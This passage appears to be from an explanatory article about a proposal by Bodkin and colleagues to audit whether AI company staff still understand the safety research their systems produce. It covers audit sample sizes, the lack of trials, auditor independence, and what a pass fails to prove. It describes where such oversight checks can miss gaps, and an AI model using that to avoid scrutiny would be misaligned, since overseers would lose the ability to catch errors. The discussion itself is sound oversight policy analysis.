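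Auditors can detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors could therefore miss a rare but critical gap unless they have some reason to look in the right place.

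No company has tried the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make a trial possible, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it, and a company racing its competitors might weaken the rules.

A pass would also not prove the research is right, because a team can understand an argument and still share its mistaken assumption. If making a superintelligence safe requires arguments that no person can follow, no team could pass, and the company would have to stop or drop the requirement. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the requirement until someone makes a strong case that AI research is safe without human understanding.
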